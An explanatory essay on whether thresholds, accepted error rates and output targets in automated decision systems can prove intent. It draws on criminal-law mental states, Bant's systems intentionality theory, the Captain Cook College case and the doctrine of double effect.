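# Can the settings of an automated decision system prove intent?

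## Thresholds, error settings, output targets and the legal meanings of intent

An automated decision system is software that sorts cases, such as insurance claims, loan applications or benefit files, and either acts on them or tells a person which ones to act on. It runs on settings, which are values and rules chosen by the developer, who builds the system, or the operator, who uses it and can usually change them. When a system harms someone, a prosecutor, a regulator or the injured person may point to a setting as evidence of what the developer or operator wanted.

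Whether a system's settings can prove intent can matter a great deal, because many legal rules treat the same harm differently depending on the state of mind behind it. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) surveys how criminal courts understand intent and notes that killing someone on purpose is murder, while killing through recklessness is usually the lesser crime of manslaughter.

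### Three kinds of setting

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims to process, of which 100 are fraudulent. A statistical model scores each claim for how likely it is to be fraudulent. The threshold is the score at or above which the system acts, here by freezing the payment until an investigator has looked at the file. With a low threshold, the system catches 80 frauds and freezes 200 honest claims. With a higher one, it catches 60 frauds and freezes 50 honest claims. A false positive is a case the system acted on but should have left alone, such as an honest claim it froze. A false negative is a case it left alone but should have acted on, such as a fraudulent claim it paid.

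| Threshold | Frauds caught | False negatives | False positives | Wrong decisions in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, so every claim is frozen | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Low | 80 | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| Higher | 60 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Above every score, so no claim is frozen | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

No row has a zero in both error columns. Some honest claims look odd and some frauds look ordinary, so the two groups' scores overlap, and moving the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other. A better model could reduce both kinds, but unless it separated the groups perfectly, somebody would still have to choose a threshold. The last column shows that at the low threshold the system makes more than twice as many mistakes as an insurer that checks nothing. Anyone who chooses that threshold knowing this must consider a missed fraud worse than a frozen honest claim, and how much worse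 can be calculated.

Operators often don't make this choice consciously, because the software comes with a default threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from scikit-learn, a free library for building such models, separates estimating a probability, such as the chance of rain, from deciding how to act on it, such as whether to take an umbrella. The library's standard yes-or-no classifiers act when the estimated probability passes 0.5, a threshold the guide describes as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". Doctors looking for tumours would want a much lower one, since missing a cancer does far more harm than ordering another test. In the guide's insurance example, tuning the threshold to a business-defined measure of utility lowered it to about 0.02. An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.5 has still accepted a particular trade-off between errors,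 perhaps without thinking about it.

The accepted error rate is the share of wrong decisions that those in charge know of and allow. They can set it as a cap before choosing the threshold. If the insurer will tolerate freezing at most 1 percent of honest claims, it can't use the low threshold, which freezes about 2 percent of them (200 of 9,900), but it can use the higher one, which freezes about 0.5 percent. They can also accept a rate afterwards, as when a manager reads a report on the system's mistakes and keeps using it. Either way, the rate depends heavily on the denominator. At the low threshold, the system gets 2.2 percent of all claims wrong, but 71 percent of the claims it freezes are honest (200 of 280). If two managers accepted this setting after each seeing only one of those figures, they would have very different ideas of what it does.

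An output target is a required number of decisions, or a limit on the time spent on each. If the insurer's board wants 280 claims frozen for investigation and the higher threshold yields only 110, the staff must lower it. Another 150 honest people then have their money held up, though nobody discussed them. A time limit affects the investigation that follows, because an investigator with five minutes for each file will probably clear fewer honest claimants than one with an afternoon.

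### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers rank states of mind by how much blame they carry. The usual American ranking comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted and many states have adapted. The Code ranks purpose highest, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The definition of purpose in the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022) follows the Code's almost word for word. German law and some other civil-law systems have a category called dolus eventualis, which ranks somewhere below knowledge.

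Suppose the insurer's claims manager chose the low threshold, and 200 honest people went without their money for weeks. She may have committed no crime, but the legal levels of intent can still describe her state of mind.

She acted with **purpose**, also called direct intent, if freezing honest claims was her "conscious object", either as an end or as a means to one. If she expected people who had to wait to give up or settle for less, and used the false positives to save money in this way, she intended them. Ashton gives the English case of a defendant who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, but still intended to corrupt a public official. She need not have liked the result, just as a dental patient can intend an extraction without liking it. The result need not have been likely either, since an assassin who fires from a hopeless distance and happens to hit still intended the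 death. The size of the error rate alone therefore can't establish purpose or rule it out.

One way to check for purpose is to imagine the false positives gone. If a model caught the same 80 frauds without freezing any honest claims, would the manager be pleased, or would her plan have failed? In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton examines two formal theories of intention that use similar imagined alternatives. The test case is a plane owner who blows up the plane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die. Under both theories, the owner does not directly intend the deaths, because they do not help secure the payout.

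Few people would excuse the plane owner on that ground, and the next level covers such cases. A person acts with **knowledge** of a result when she is practically certain that it will follow, whether or not she wants it. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder if the defendant realised that death or serious injury was virtually certain.

If the claims manager read the test results, she was practically certain that the system would freeze some honest claims. Automation makes this sort of certainty easy to reach, because small risks add up over many cases. Even if the system froze only one honest claim in a thousand, each independently of the rest, the chance of at least one false positive among 9,900 would be above 99.99 percent. Yet any given honest claimant faced a risk of only about 2 percent at the low threshold, which is far from practical certainty.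 Whether she meets the standard therefore depends on whether the result in question is that some honest people lose their payments or that a particular person does. One proposal in American tort law would recognize certainty only about harm to a particular person or to a small, local group, which would exclude much statistical knowledge.

Someone who leaves the error report unopened may still count as knowing what it shows. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes that it does not. This rule applies to existing facts, such as whether the system is already freezing honest claims. The test for future results is still practical certainty.

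**Dolus eventualis** means foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it. In Germany it counts as a full form of intent. Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf (2021), in *Developments in German Criminal Law*, discuss it through the case of two men who raced their cars down a Berlin shopping street in 2016. The men ran red lights and drove at more than three times the speed limit until one of them hit and killed a driver who had a green light. Both were trying to win the race, not to kill anyone, but in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the murder conviction of the racer who hit the driver. It reasoned that he knew how extraordinarily dangerous his driving was, and that this indicated he would accept a fatal crash. Critics replied that a man who believes he will win a race also believes he will reach the finish, and so trusts that nothing will go wrong.

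That dispute depends on the person's attitude. The same court had said in 2018 that danger and probability alone are not decisive. An international trial chamber, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, said that the actor "reconciles himself" with the likelihood of death, and that even conduct of minimal risk can qualify. An accepted error rate may not prove this state of mind, even though the phrase describes a form of acceptance. The manager may have tolerated 200 wrong freezes because she trusted the investigators to release the money before anybody suffered. If her trust was reasonable, a German court would generally call this deliberate negligence.

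In the Berlin case, the court threw out the first convictions because, on the trial judges' findings, the drivers had accepted a death only once it was too late to brake. Timing is less of an obstacle for a prosecutor relying on a threshold, because the manager can change it at any time. If she learns of the errors in March and leaves the threshold alone in April, she knows about them while she can still act.

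Under the Code, **recklessness** means knowingly running a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk, where ignoring it is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Proving it doesn't require showing whether the manager accepted the harm or trusted that it would not happen, and Davaanyam and colleagues report that several German scholars want a similar category for that reason. It does require judging whether the risk was worth running, which depends partly on how serious the harm would be. As Ashton observes, a 0.5 percent chance of breaking a window is not the same as a 0.5 percent chance of killing someone. The threshold and test data together show how likely the harm is, but not whether a frozen claim means a late bumper repair or a missed rent payment.

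**Negligence** is the lowest level of fault, and the only one that can apply to a person who was unaware of the risk but should have been aware of it. A manager who left the cut-off at its default and never asked how many honest claims the system was freezing might well be negligent, if a reasonable person in her job would have asked.

Jurisdictions differ on which of these mental states count as intent. The *Model Penal Code* limits it to purpose. English courts can extend it to virtual certainty, and German courts extend it to dolus eventualis. A manager who knew about the 200 honest claimants, did not want them to suffer and went ahead anyway may therefore have intended the harm in Berlin but not in New Jersey, even if the threshold and the memo were the same.

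### Motive and proof

Motive is the reason for acting. *The Unity of Motive* (Guver, 2024) discusses a theory that treats motive as the "why" of an action and intention as the "what". A rival theory treats a motive as a further intention, so that the manager has an immediate intention to freeze claims and an ulterior one to save money. For most purposes, courts don't need to choose between these theories. According to New York Courts' *Motive to Commit an Offense*, jurors in New York may weigh evidence of motive and may convict without any, but may not convict on motive alone. Nearly every insurer has a motive to save money. That motive becomes significant when there is reason to think the insurer meant to save money through wrongly frozen claims.

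Nobody can observe the manager's intention, so it has to be proved by evidence. The trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case, told jurors that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see what was inside, and that they must go by what the defendant did and said and by the circumstances. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 223. Direct and Circumstantial Evidence* (2025), a standard instruction for jurors, uses rain to explain the difference between direct and circumstantial evidence. A witness who saw rain gives direct evidence of it, while one who saw someone come in wearing a wet raincoat gives circumstantial evidence, from which jurors may infer rain. Neither kind automatically deserves more weight.

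An email in which the manager wrote "set it low, they'll give up" would be close to direct evidence of purpose. The threshold itself is only circumstantial evidence. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 225. Circumstantial Evidence* (2025) allows jurors to infer intent from such evidence only if it is "the only reasonable conclusion". A low threshold would suit an insurer that wanted to wear down honest claimants, but also one that wanted to stop fraud and thought a few weeks' delay mattered little. Without other evidence, jurors would have to find purpose unproved. Knowledge is easier to prove. If the test report was on the manager's desk with her initials on it, the only reasonable conclusion may be that she knew. The "only reasonable conclusion" rule is a strict standard for criminal trials. The same threshold could count for more in a civil case, where the claimant usually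 has to show only that something is more likely than not.

Some fields of law require less proof of a person's mental state than others. Disparate-impact law, which covers neutral-looking rules that burden one protected group more than others, requires no proof of intent. A design-defect case mainly concerns the product, often whether a safer design was feasible at reasonable cost, rather than what its maker wanted. By contrast, the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* ordinarily requires that the accused meant to cause the result or was aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events.

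There are three main views of what a setting can prove. The first is that people who design a system to work in a certain way show what they intend. The second is that a setting shows what the person who chose it foresaw and accepted, but not what they were aiming at. The third is that the law should judge the setting itself and disregard the state of mind of whoever chose it.

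## The view that a system's design shows its owner's intention

The claims manager in the insurance example is an easy case for a court because she chose the threshold herself and had the test report. In a large insurer, several people would probably share that work. A data team builds the model, the software supplies a default threshold, a finance director asks for more investigations, and complaints about frozen payments go to a call centre in another city. It is possible that none of these people wanted honest claimants to suffer, or even knew how many there were. On the first view of what a setting can prove, the company may still have intended the result, and a court can find that intention in how the company built and ran its system.

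### Why look past the individuals

The Australian law professor Elise Bant gives the fullest version of this view, which she calls systems intentionality, in *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022). She begins with the identification theory, the rule English courts have traditionally used, under which a company has a guilty state of mind only if a senior person who represents its "directing mind and will" has one. In practice that means the board, the managing director and perhaps a few others. Bant quotes the legal scholar James Gobert's complaint that the theory "works best in cases where it is needed least". It suits a family firm whose owner decides everything, but in a large company the relevant information is often scattered among many employees and never reaches the board, and an automated process may act with hardly any human involvement.

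The rule also rewards ignorance. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, describe boards that readily admit they noticed nothing while misconduct was rampant, since a company can often escape blame if its directors knew nothing. They also criticize the older alternatives. Vicarious liability makes a company answer for what its employees do, so one bad employee can make a careful company liable, while a culpable company escapes liability if no single employee committed the wrong. Courts could instead combine what different employees knew, but Bant and Faugno doubt that a company is simply the sum of the people in it.

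### From a recipe to an intention

Bant proposes that a company's state of mind is "manifested" in its systems, policies and practices, meaning that a system both reveals the company's intention and embodies it. A company has no brain or memory of its own, so it needs procedures to make people act consistently, and procedures exist to get something done. Her example is a cook who follows a cake recipe and plainly intends to bake a cake. We can tell this without knowing anything else about the cook, and it doesn't matter whether the cook beats the eggs by hand or uses a programmable food processor. The cook must also know roughly what the ingredients and steps are to follow the recipe, so a company must know at least the broad outline of a system that it runs.

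So far this shows only what Bant calls general intention, meaning that the company acted deliberately. An insurer that freezes every claim above a threshold does so on purpose, but it may not also aim to freeze honest ones. Under Bant's further test, a court may find that the company specifically intended a result if its system is apt to produce that result and always or usually does.

Her best example is an Australian case from 2005. A company called National Exchange wrote to shareholders offering to buy their shares for far less than they were worth. The second page of the offer gave a correct range of values, and 257 people accepted anyway. The scheme could make money only if some recipients failed to look after their own interests. A court could therefore conclude, without a memo from any director, that the company must have known such people existed and counted on them.

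Under this theory, a company's intention is shown by the system it actually runs, even if its policy manual describes something different. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, adds that omitted steps and default settings often express a company's choices very clearly. On her view, an insurer that ran its model for years at the software's default threshold would have trouble arguing that it had made no choice.

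### When the company calls it a mistake

Companies caught doing harm through automation often blame a "systems error". Bant responds with another cooking example, in which a cook claims to be using a cake recipe but produces pancakes. The first few times, this may well be a mistake. But if the cook keeps following the same steps and starts charging for the pancakes, the recipe is for pancakes.

Bant applies this view to AMP, an Australian financial group whose automated systems charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice between 2015 and 2019. Some customers were bound to die, and the systems had no working mechanism for stopping the fees when they did. The systems had worked as designed. On Bant's account, AMP could call the charges an error only if it could show that some step had failed or that someone had set the system up wrongly.

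In her 2025 article she puts the burden of proving a mistake on the company, because a system rarely runs according to its own terms by accident. The company can meet that burden, for example by showing that a part broke down or an employee sabotaged the process. A prompt correction is also good evidence that the company did not want the result.

The history of a threshold therefore matters. If the insurer raises the threshold soon after learning how many honest claims it has frozen, it can believably say the low setting was a mistake. That explanation is hard to believe if the insurer is still freezing honest claims at the same rate a year later. But neither the low threshold nor the failure to correct it shows whether the insurer wants honest claimants to give up or merely tolerates the delays.

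### Captain Cook College

Bant's theory reached Australia's highest court in August 2024, in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*. Productivity Partners traded as Captain Cook College and sold online vocational courses. Under a loan scheme, the government paid the College each student's fee, and the student then owed the government that fee plus 20 percent. Students incurred the debt if they were still enrolled on the "census date", two weeks into a unit, even if they had never logged in.

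The College recruited through agents, who earned commission only on students who stayed enrolled past that date. Some agents pressured people, offered free laptops or filled in the forms themselves. According to the law firm Ashurst's case summary, *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*, the College recorded more than 200 complaints about agents in two years.

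Two safeguards limited the damage. First, College staff telephoned each new student, without the agent present, to check that the student was genuine, understood the debt and was suited to the course. Second, the College withdrew students who did not attend the first week online and could not be reached after at least nine attempts. In the first eight months of 2015, about half of all students left before the census date, many of them because the College withdrew them in this way.

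The agents were unhappy with the enrolment process, and by August 2015 revenue had fallen. On 7 September the College abolished both safeguards. Students now rang the College, usually with the agent beside them, and answered mostly yes-or-no questions. Nothing replaced the withdrawal process. *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024), a legal blog post, quotes at length the part of the judgment where Justice Edelman set out the results.

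| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income from the loan scheme | $326,125 (August 2015) | About $18.9 million (December 2015) |
| Students who left before the census date | About 50% (January to August 2015) | 24% (October 2015) |
| Students past the census date who completed no unit | 81.9% | 98.9% |

One support officer could contact only about a tenth of the 400 to 500 students allocated to her. Several of them shared a single email address. Johnson Winter Slattery (2024), another law firm, says the College claimed about $54 million in revenue for unwitting or unsuitable students.

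The College had good reason to expect something like this. Sero, a partner company that provided the same courses, had neither safeguard. A report in late 2014 found that about 84 percent of Sero's students had passed the census date without opening the learning system, compared with 21 percent at the College. Senior College staff discussed the report at meetings months before they removed the safeguards.

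The consumer regulator sued under a law against "unconscionable" business conduct, meaning roughly conduct far outside acceptable commercial standards. It won in the lower courts. The College appealed, arguing among other things that it had not intended the risks to come about. All seven judges of the High Court dismissed the appeal, but they gave different reasons for rejecting this argument.

Justice Gordon wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems" and that systems are "inherently purposive". She adopted Bant's statement that "any system reveals the corporate intention" as well as embodying it. She listed sales scripts, pay criteria, complaint processes and "default settings on automated programs" among the evidence that can prove a system, so she did not confine the approach to telephone calls. To make a profit, the College had dismantled controls that it knew protected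 students. In her view, the court could and should infer from the system's design that this was the end the College intended.

Justice Edelman defined intention more exactly, as covering only what someone chooses as an end or as a means to one. Foreseeing a result, even an inevitable one, only helps to prove that choice. This is as demanding as purpose in the *Model Penal Code*, and means the same thing. He accepted that the College did not want agents to misbehave for its own sake, since it still had a complaints procedure. A lower court had likewise found that it "was not seeking agent misconduct". But profits would rise through more unsuitable enrolments and more enrolments involving misconduct, and he concluded that the College had chosen both as means. It didn't matter whether any individual at the College had made that choice.

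### Purpose, or a risk accepted for profit?

Most of the court did not need to find intention in the system's design. Ashurst explains that Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot, with two other judges agreeing, held that the College's argument was wrong in principle. A court could consider reasonably foreseeable results, including more unsuitable students and more undetected misconduct. They distinguished this from a "mere risk" in a commercial judgment that later turns out badly. So the College would have lost even if it had only foreseen the harm and gone ahead. The case is therefore stronger authority for liability without intention than for finding intention in a system's design.

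Still, Justices Gordon and Edelman may have been right about this particular college. One way to check is to apply the test used earlier for the claims manager and ask whether the plan would still have worked without the harm. The old withdrawal process affected only students who had not turned up and could not be reached, so abolishing it could bring in more fees only by keeping those students enrolled past the census date. A few of them might have started late, and the College saved some phone calls, but the change would have earned it almost nothing if every student had been keen. Keeping absent students enrolled therefore looks like a means to profit.

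The telephone check is a harder case, because dropping it also let genuine students enrol faster. If honest agents had enrolled as many students, the College would presumably have been pleased. The agents' misconduct therefore looks more like a foreseen side effect, as the passengers' deaths were in the plane example. Justice Edelman treated unsuitable enrolments and agent misconduct alike, which seems hasty.

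The evidence also went well beyond the design. Even with both safeguards in place, 81.9 percent of the students who passed the census date completed no unit, so anyone judging the College by its output alone would have condemned the old system too. The new system differed because the College had removed protections that worked, after seeing Sero's figures, and its papers showed that it did so to raise revenue. The trial judge said that if the College had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how, "the situation would have been quite different". This suggests that, for an automated system, a dated change to a threshold with a recorded reason will usually be better evidence of purpose than the threshold itself.

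### How far the theory reaches

The theory is about organisations and is much less useful in a case against a person. The High Court also held Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the College's parent company, liable for his part in the scheme. The judges examined the meetings he had chaired and the reports he had received to decide what he knew. Bant accepts the difference, writing that courts infer a human being's state of mind from outward acts but "construe" a company's, much as they would interpret a document.

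A prosecutor of the claims manager would therefore still have to infer from evidence what she wanted. The insurer's intention, however, consists partly of the design itself, so there is no hidden wish that the design might misrepresent. A sceptic could fairly reply that Bant has changed the meaning of "intention" to make it provable. Justice Edelman more or less concedes the point when he calls a company a "construct" and its actions and intentions a "heuristic", a useful way of describing legal rules. If the sceptic is right, a finding that the insurer "intended" to freeze honest claims means less than the same finding about its manager.

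Bant has since extended the theory to groups of companies, where a parent may reveal its intentions through a system that its subsidiaries carry out. She also disagrees with Justice Edelman's reference to systems built "with the authority of senior persons", because she worries that it would let directors plead ignorance again. Companies can adopt bad practices without senior approval, for instance by training new staff to follow them and paying bonuses for doing so.

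Bant's own examples don't always show purpose. In a 2018 case about another training company, the judge found "callous indifference" to consumer protection, which she says is probably a form of recklessness. The theory has had less success outside Australia. The Law Commission of England and Wales examined it in 2022 and did not recommend it as an immediate reform, though it thought lawmakers might use it for specific offences later. Bant hopes the theory will be applied more widely in Australia. In Lawyers Weekly's *High Court decision a gamechanger for corporate fraudsters*, she suggests that the ruling may also apply to public bodies and to abuses such as Robodebt, the Australian government's automated welfare-debt scheme.

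### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The British management theorist Stafford Beer expressed a similar view when he said that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and thought an organisation's actions were a better starting point for understanding it than its managers' good intentions.

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does* (2025). He argued that a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients does not aim to lose the rest, and that the Ukrainian army does not aim to be stuck in a stalemate with Russia. Both are trying to do better, and something is stopping them. Defenders of Beer replied that he was never describing anybody's wishes. They read the maxim as advice to ignore an organisation's mission statement and look at what it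 keeps producing and fails to fix.

That is sensible advice, but on this reading we can no longer use the maxim to infer what anyone intended. It is also little help with a threshold, because the insurer's system both catches frauds and freezes honest claims, and the maxim gives no way to tell which the insurer intended. Bant's theory works better because it allows for mistakes and takes account of how the company responds to them. But if a court applies her test for results literally, the same objection applies, since the hospital also "usually" loses some of its patients. *National Exchange* is a stronger example because the company could profit only if people accepted a bad offer.

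### Objectives that someone had to write down

Software may offer better evidence than an office procedure. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager who turns down a job applicant can give any reason afterwards, and may not know the real one. Someone who builds a hiring algorithm has to specify which outcome it should predict, what information it may use and which past cases it will learn from. An investigator can examine those choices, then change an application and run it again to see whether the answer changes. The argument depends mainly on the choices people made in building the algorithm, so it can hold even if the finished formula is too complicated for anyone to follow. It also depends on laws that require developers to keep the records and hand them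 over.

A model's written objective could sometimes settle what the insurer intended. Training a model to predict which claims investigators will confirm as fraudulent fits an honest purpose, while training it to predict which claimants will give up if their money is a month late would come close to proving that the insurer wanted them to give up. Many real objectives would probably fall between the two. If the developer tells the model to maximise the money saved on frozen claims, for example, the model counts a stopped fraud and an honest claimant who gave up as the same kind of success. An investigator could prove that the insurer drew no distinction between them, but would need other evidence to show whether it wanted honest people to give up or had never thought about them.

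## The views that a setting does not prove purpose

The insurer's lawyer could concede nearly everything an investigator finds, including that the company chose the low threshold, read the test report, knew that about 200 honest people would go without their money, and accepted that. She would argue that none of this makes freezing honest claims the company's aim. Philosophers and lawyers in an old tradition would agree, and would add that courts must keep aiming at harm separate from accepting it, because the difference matters a great deal. Some more recent legal scholars would also agree with her, but think the difference hardly matters. They think courts dealing with AI should mostly stop asking about aims and ask instead whether people ran the system reasonably.

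### Aiming at harm and accepting it

The older tradition relies on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers set four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and the good must be weighty enough to justify allowing the bad.

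*Plans and their Accomplishment*, a philosophical work on the doctrine, gives an example that closely resembles an accepted error rate. A drug company makes a rubella vaccine knowing that a few patients will die of side effects. Their deaths do not protect anyone from rubella, and the company is not to blame for them if the public benefit is large enough. The insurer can make a similar argument, since freezing an honest claim does not catch a fraud.

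This does not excuse everyone who causes harm they foresaw but did not intend. According to the encyclopedia, a doctor can't treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and call the death a side effect. The philosopher Michael Walzer adds that people who cause foreseen harm must try to reduce it, even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. An insurer that could release wrongly frozen money in two days but takes six weeks has done something wrong, whatever it intended.

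The English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham supplied terms for the distinction in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He called a result directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped cause the person to act. If the person thought the result likely but that prospect did not help cause the act, he called it obliquely intentional. English law uses "oblique intent" more narrowly. If the claims manager thought about the 200 honest claimants at all, she presumably counted them as a reason against the low threshold, in which case they can't have led her to choose it. In *Feeney*, a 1979 discrimination case, the US Supreme Court similarly distinguished acting "because of" a result from acting "in spite of" it.

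### Bratman's two bombers

Philosophers usually discuss the distinction through two wartime pilots. The best-known version is in Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987; passage reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*). Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to terrorise the enemy population by killing the children. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that this will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried about them a lot and has decided that destroying the plant is worth their deaths.

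On the commonsense view that Bratman describes, only Terror Bomber intends the deaths, though Bratman does not deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally. A person can knowingly and deliberately do something that is no part of what he is trying to bring about.

Bratman distinguishes the pilots by the roles an intention plays in a person's planning. First, it requires him to work out how to achieve what he intends. Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full and which bombs will kill the most children. Second, it rules out conflicting plans. If moving troops nearby would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has a reason to leave the troops where they are. Third, it guides his efforts. If he hears in mid-flight that the children have moved to another building, he changes course. Strategic Bomber has no reason to do any of this, and if the school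 empties before he arrives, he bombs the plant anyway. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) later expressed these three roles in a formal logic that lets an agent foresee a side effect without intending it.

All three marks can leave traces in a company's files. The minutes might record a discussion of how to keep honest claimants waiting. The manager might have rejected a proposal for a free and quick way to release low-risk claims because people would stop settling for less. Or she might have lowered the threshold after the number of honest claims frozen fell, in order to bring it back up. Captain Cook College did something similar when it needed revenue, by abolishing the process that had been withdrawing absent students.

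These marks support the test applied earlier to the claims manager. They also raise the question of whether an operator would count the system as failing, or adjust it until the harm returned, if the harm stopped and everything else stayed the same. That condition matters because a month with no honest claims among the frozen ones would worry any competent manager, since it would suggest that the investigators had stopped clearing people. Her worry about the figures would not be evidence that she wants honest people to suffer.

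The test has two limits. First, adjustments can be good evidence of purpose, but their absence doesn't rule it out, because an operator who wants the harm and is already getting plenty of it never needs to adjust anything. Second, the test doesn't measure character. Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option. Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* uses this remark to question how much the example can show about morality. Likewise, an insurer that did not aim to wear people down this time might have been willing to do so if catching fraud had not been profitable enough.

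### Testing an accepted error rate

The insurer's 1 percent cap lets it freeze up to 99 honest claims, but at the higher threshold it freezes 50. The insurer does not try to freeze another 49 and is glad to stay below the cap, so by this test the false positives are a side effect.

Now suppose the staff lower the threshold until the system freezes all 99. This also catches more frauds, and the staff would presumably be glad to catch them without the errors. Their conduct would still look much worse, because the records would show a deliberate change to the setting and almost twice as many wrongly frozen claims.

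It is easier to tell what a manager wants when she can catch the same frauds with fewer errors. Suppose the insurer buys a better model, which catches the same 80 frauds as the old one did at the low threshold but freezes only 20 honest claims instead of 200. If the manager is happy with that, she was only putting up with the errors. If she lowers the threshold until the system again freezes 200 honest claims, though it catches hardly any more frauds, she needs to explain why. She might have a reason, such as a quota of 280 files a month for the investigators.

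An accepted error rate can show more than foresight, even when it doesn't show purpose. In *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, Rozeboom (2015) describes a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview but treats leaving the child at school as something he only predicts. Rozeboom argues that the father hasn't fully made up his mind, because that would require him to be willing to accept that result. A rational decision therefore includes the bad effects a person foresees, even if she doesn't intend them. Rozeboom borrows the phrase "deliberate toleration" for this willingness to accept them.

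A manager who signs off on a 2 percent error rate fits that description fairly well. Her signature is evidence that she accepted that some honest claims would be frozen, so she can't easily say that she only predicted it. This could help to prove dolus eventualis, but only for the harms she foresaw.

### Harm that is too close to the means

Critics of double effect argue that a clever defendant could redescribe almost any intended harm as a side effect. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett observed that Terror Bomber only needs the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that the children are dead. His plan would work just as well if they then came back to life, so he could claim to intend only that they seem dead. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the general worry that what first looks like an intended bad effect may turn out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to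 a foreseen bad one.

This is a problem for the test too. The test would wrongly clear Terror Bomber, because he would not count his raid as a failure if the children only seemed dead and the enemy surrendered.

Automated systems can produce the same difficulty through arithmetic. Only 100 of the insurer's 10,000 claims are fraudulent. If the manager knows this and orders the system to freeze 280, at least 180 of the frozen claims must be honest. Her claim that she intended 280 freezes and merely foresaw that most would hit honest people would be unconvincing. No better model could freeze 280 claims without freezing honest ones. An ordinary threshold is different, because a better model could catch the same frauds with fewer errors. One rough way to judge closeness, then, is to ask whether any change to the system could remove the harm and still give the operator what she wanted.

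That works for quotas, but it doesn't solve the philosophical problem, since somebody could always imagine a way to make living children seem dead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged. One reply, from the philosopher Warren Quinn, is that the harm itself need not be intended. It is enough that the person deliberately involves the victims in something for his own purposes, and that they are harmed by being involved. Terror Bomber does this to the children even if he only needs them to seem dead. Quinn thinks that harm of this kind needs a stronger justification than an ordinary side effect does.

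On Quinn's approach, the insurer may have more to justify than the vaccine example suggested. It deliberately holds back each suspicious payment to check the claim, and honest claimants suffer because their payments are held back. That is arguably direct involvement. It would be a reason to expect more from the insurer, such as quick checks and compensation for delay, but it wouldn't show that the insurer wanted anyone to suffer.

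Lawyers have a simpler reply, because they don't have to classify every serious wrong as purposeful. Ashton quotes a proposal from the Law Commission of England and Wales that would treat a person as intending a result if he knows that it will follow, in the ordinary course of events, if his plan succeeds. Ashton applies this to a plane owner whose bomb has a 1.5 percent chance of going off. The passengers will probably survive, but if the bomb goes off they will die, so the owner obliquely intends their deaths. A court can convict him without claiming that he wanted them dead. The closeness objection is therefore a bigger problem for double effect as a moral theory than for the legal distinction between purpose and knowledge.

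Some philosophers doubt that intention explains what is wrong even in the clearest cases. In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci supposes that both pilots, Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber, believe either killing the children or destroying the plant would weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber could then have reached the same goal in a much less terrible way but didn't. In Di Nucci's view, this choice is what makes him worse than Strategic Bomber, and an observer can condemn it without deciding which deaths were means and which were side effects.

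Asking jurors what somebody intended also raises a practical worry. Research by Joshua Knobe suggests that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley, which then kills a workman. A person might say the death was intended if the aim was to save a rare wildflower, but merely foreseen if the aim was to save five people. If jurors reason this way, they may find that an insurer intended to freeze honest claims because they already think it behaved badly.

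### Judging the system instead of the mind

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose to avoid most of these questions. They argue that software does not have intentions in the way that people do, so if liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by using a program for work that would get an employee into trouble. They think nobody should get an easier duty by replacing a person with software. They therefore suggest treating the program as an agent that acts for people and creates risks, and holding the people who build or use it to objective standards, such as reasonable care, regardless of what they intended.

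Ayres and Balkin give the example of a chatbot that invents a list of crimes when a user asks what somebody has done. If the victim is a public figure, American defamation law requires "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That test makes no sense for a chatbot. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot like a badly designed product and look at whether the developer tested it, chose its training data carefully, filtered its output and warned users.

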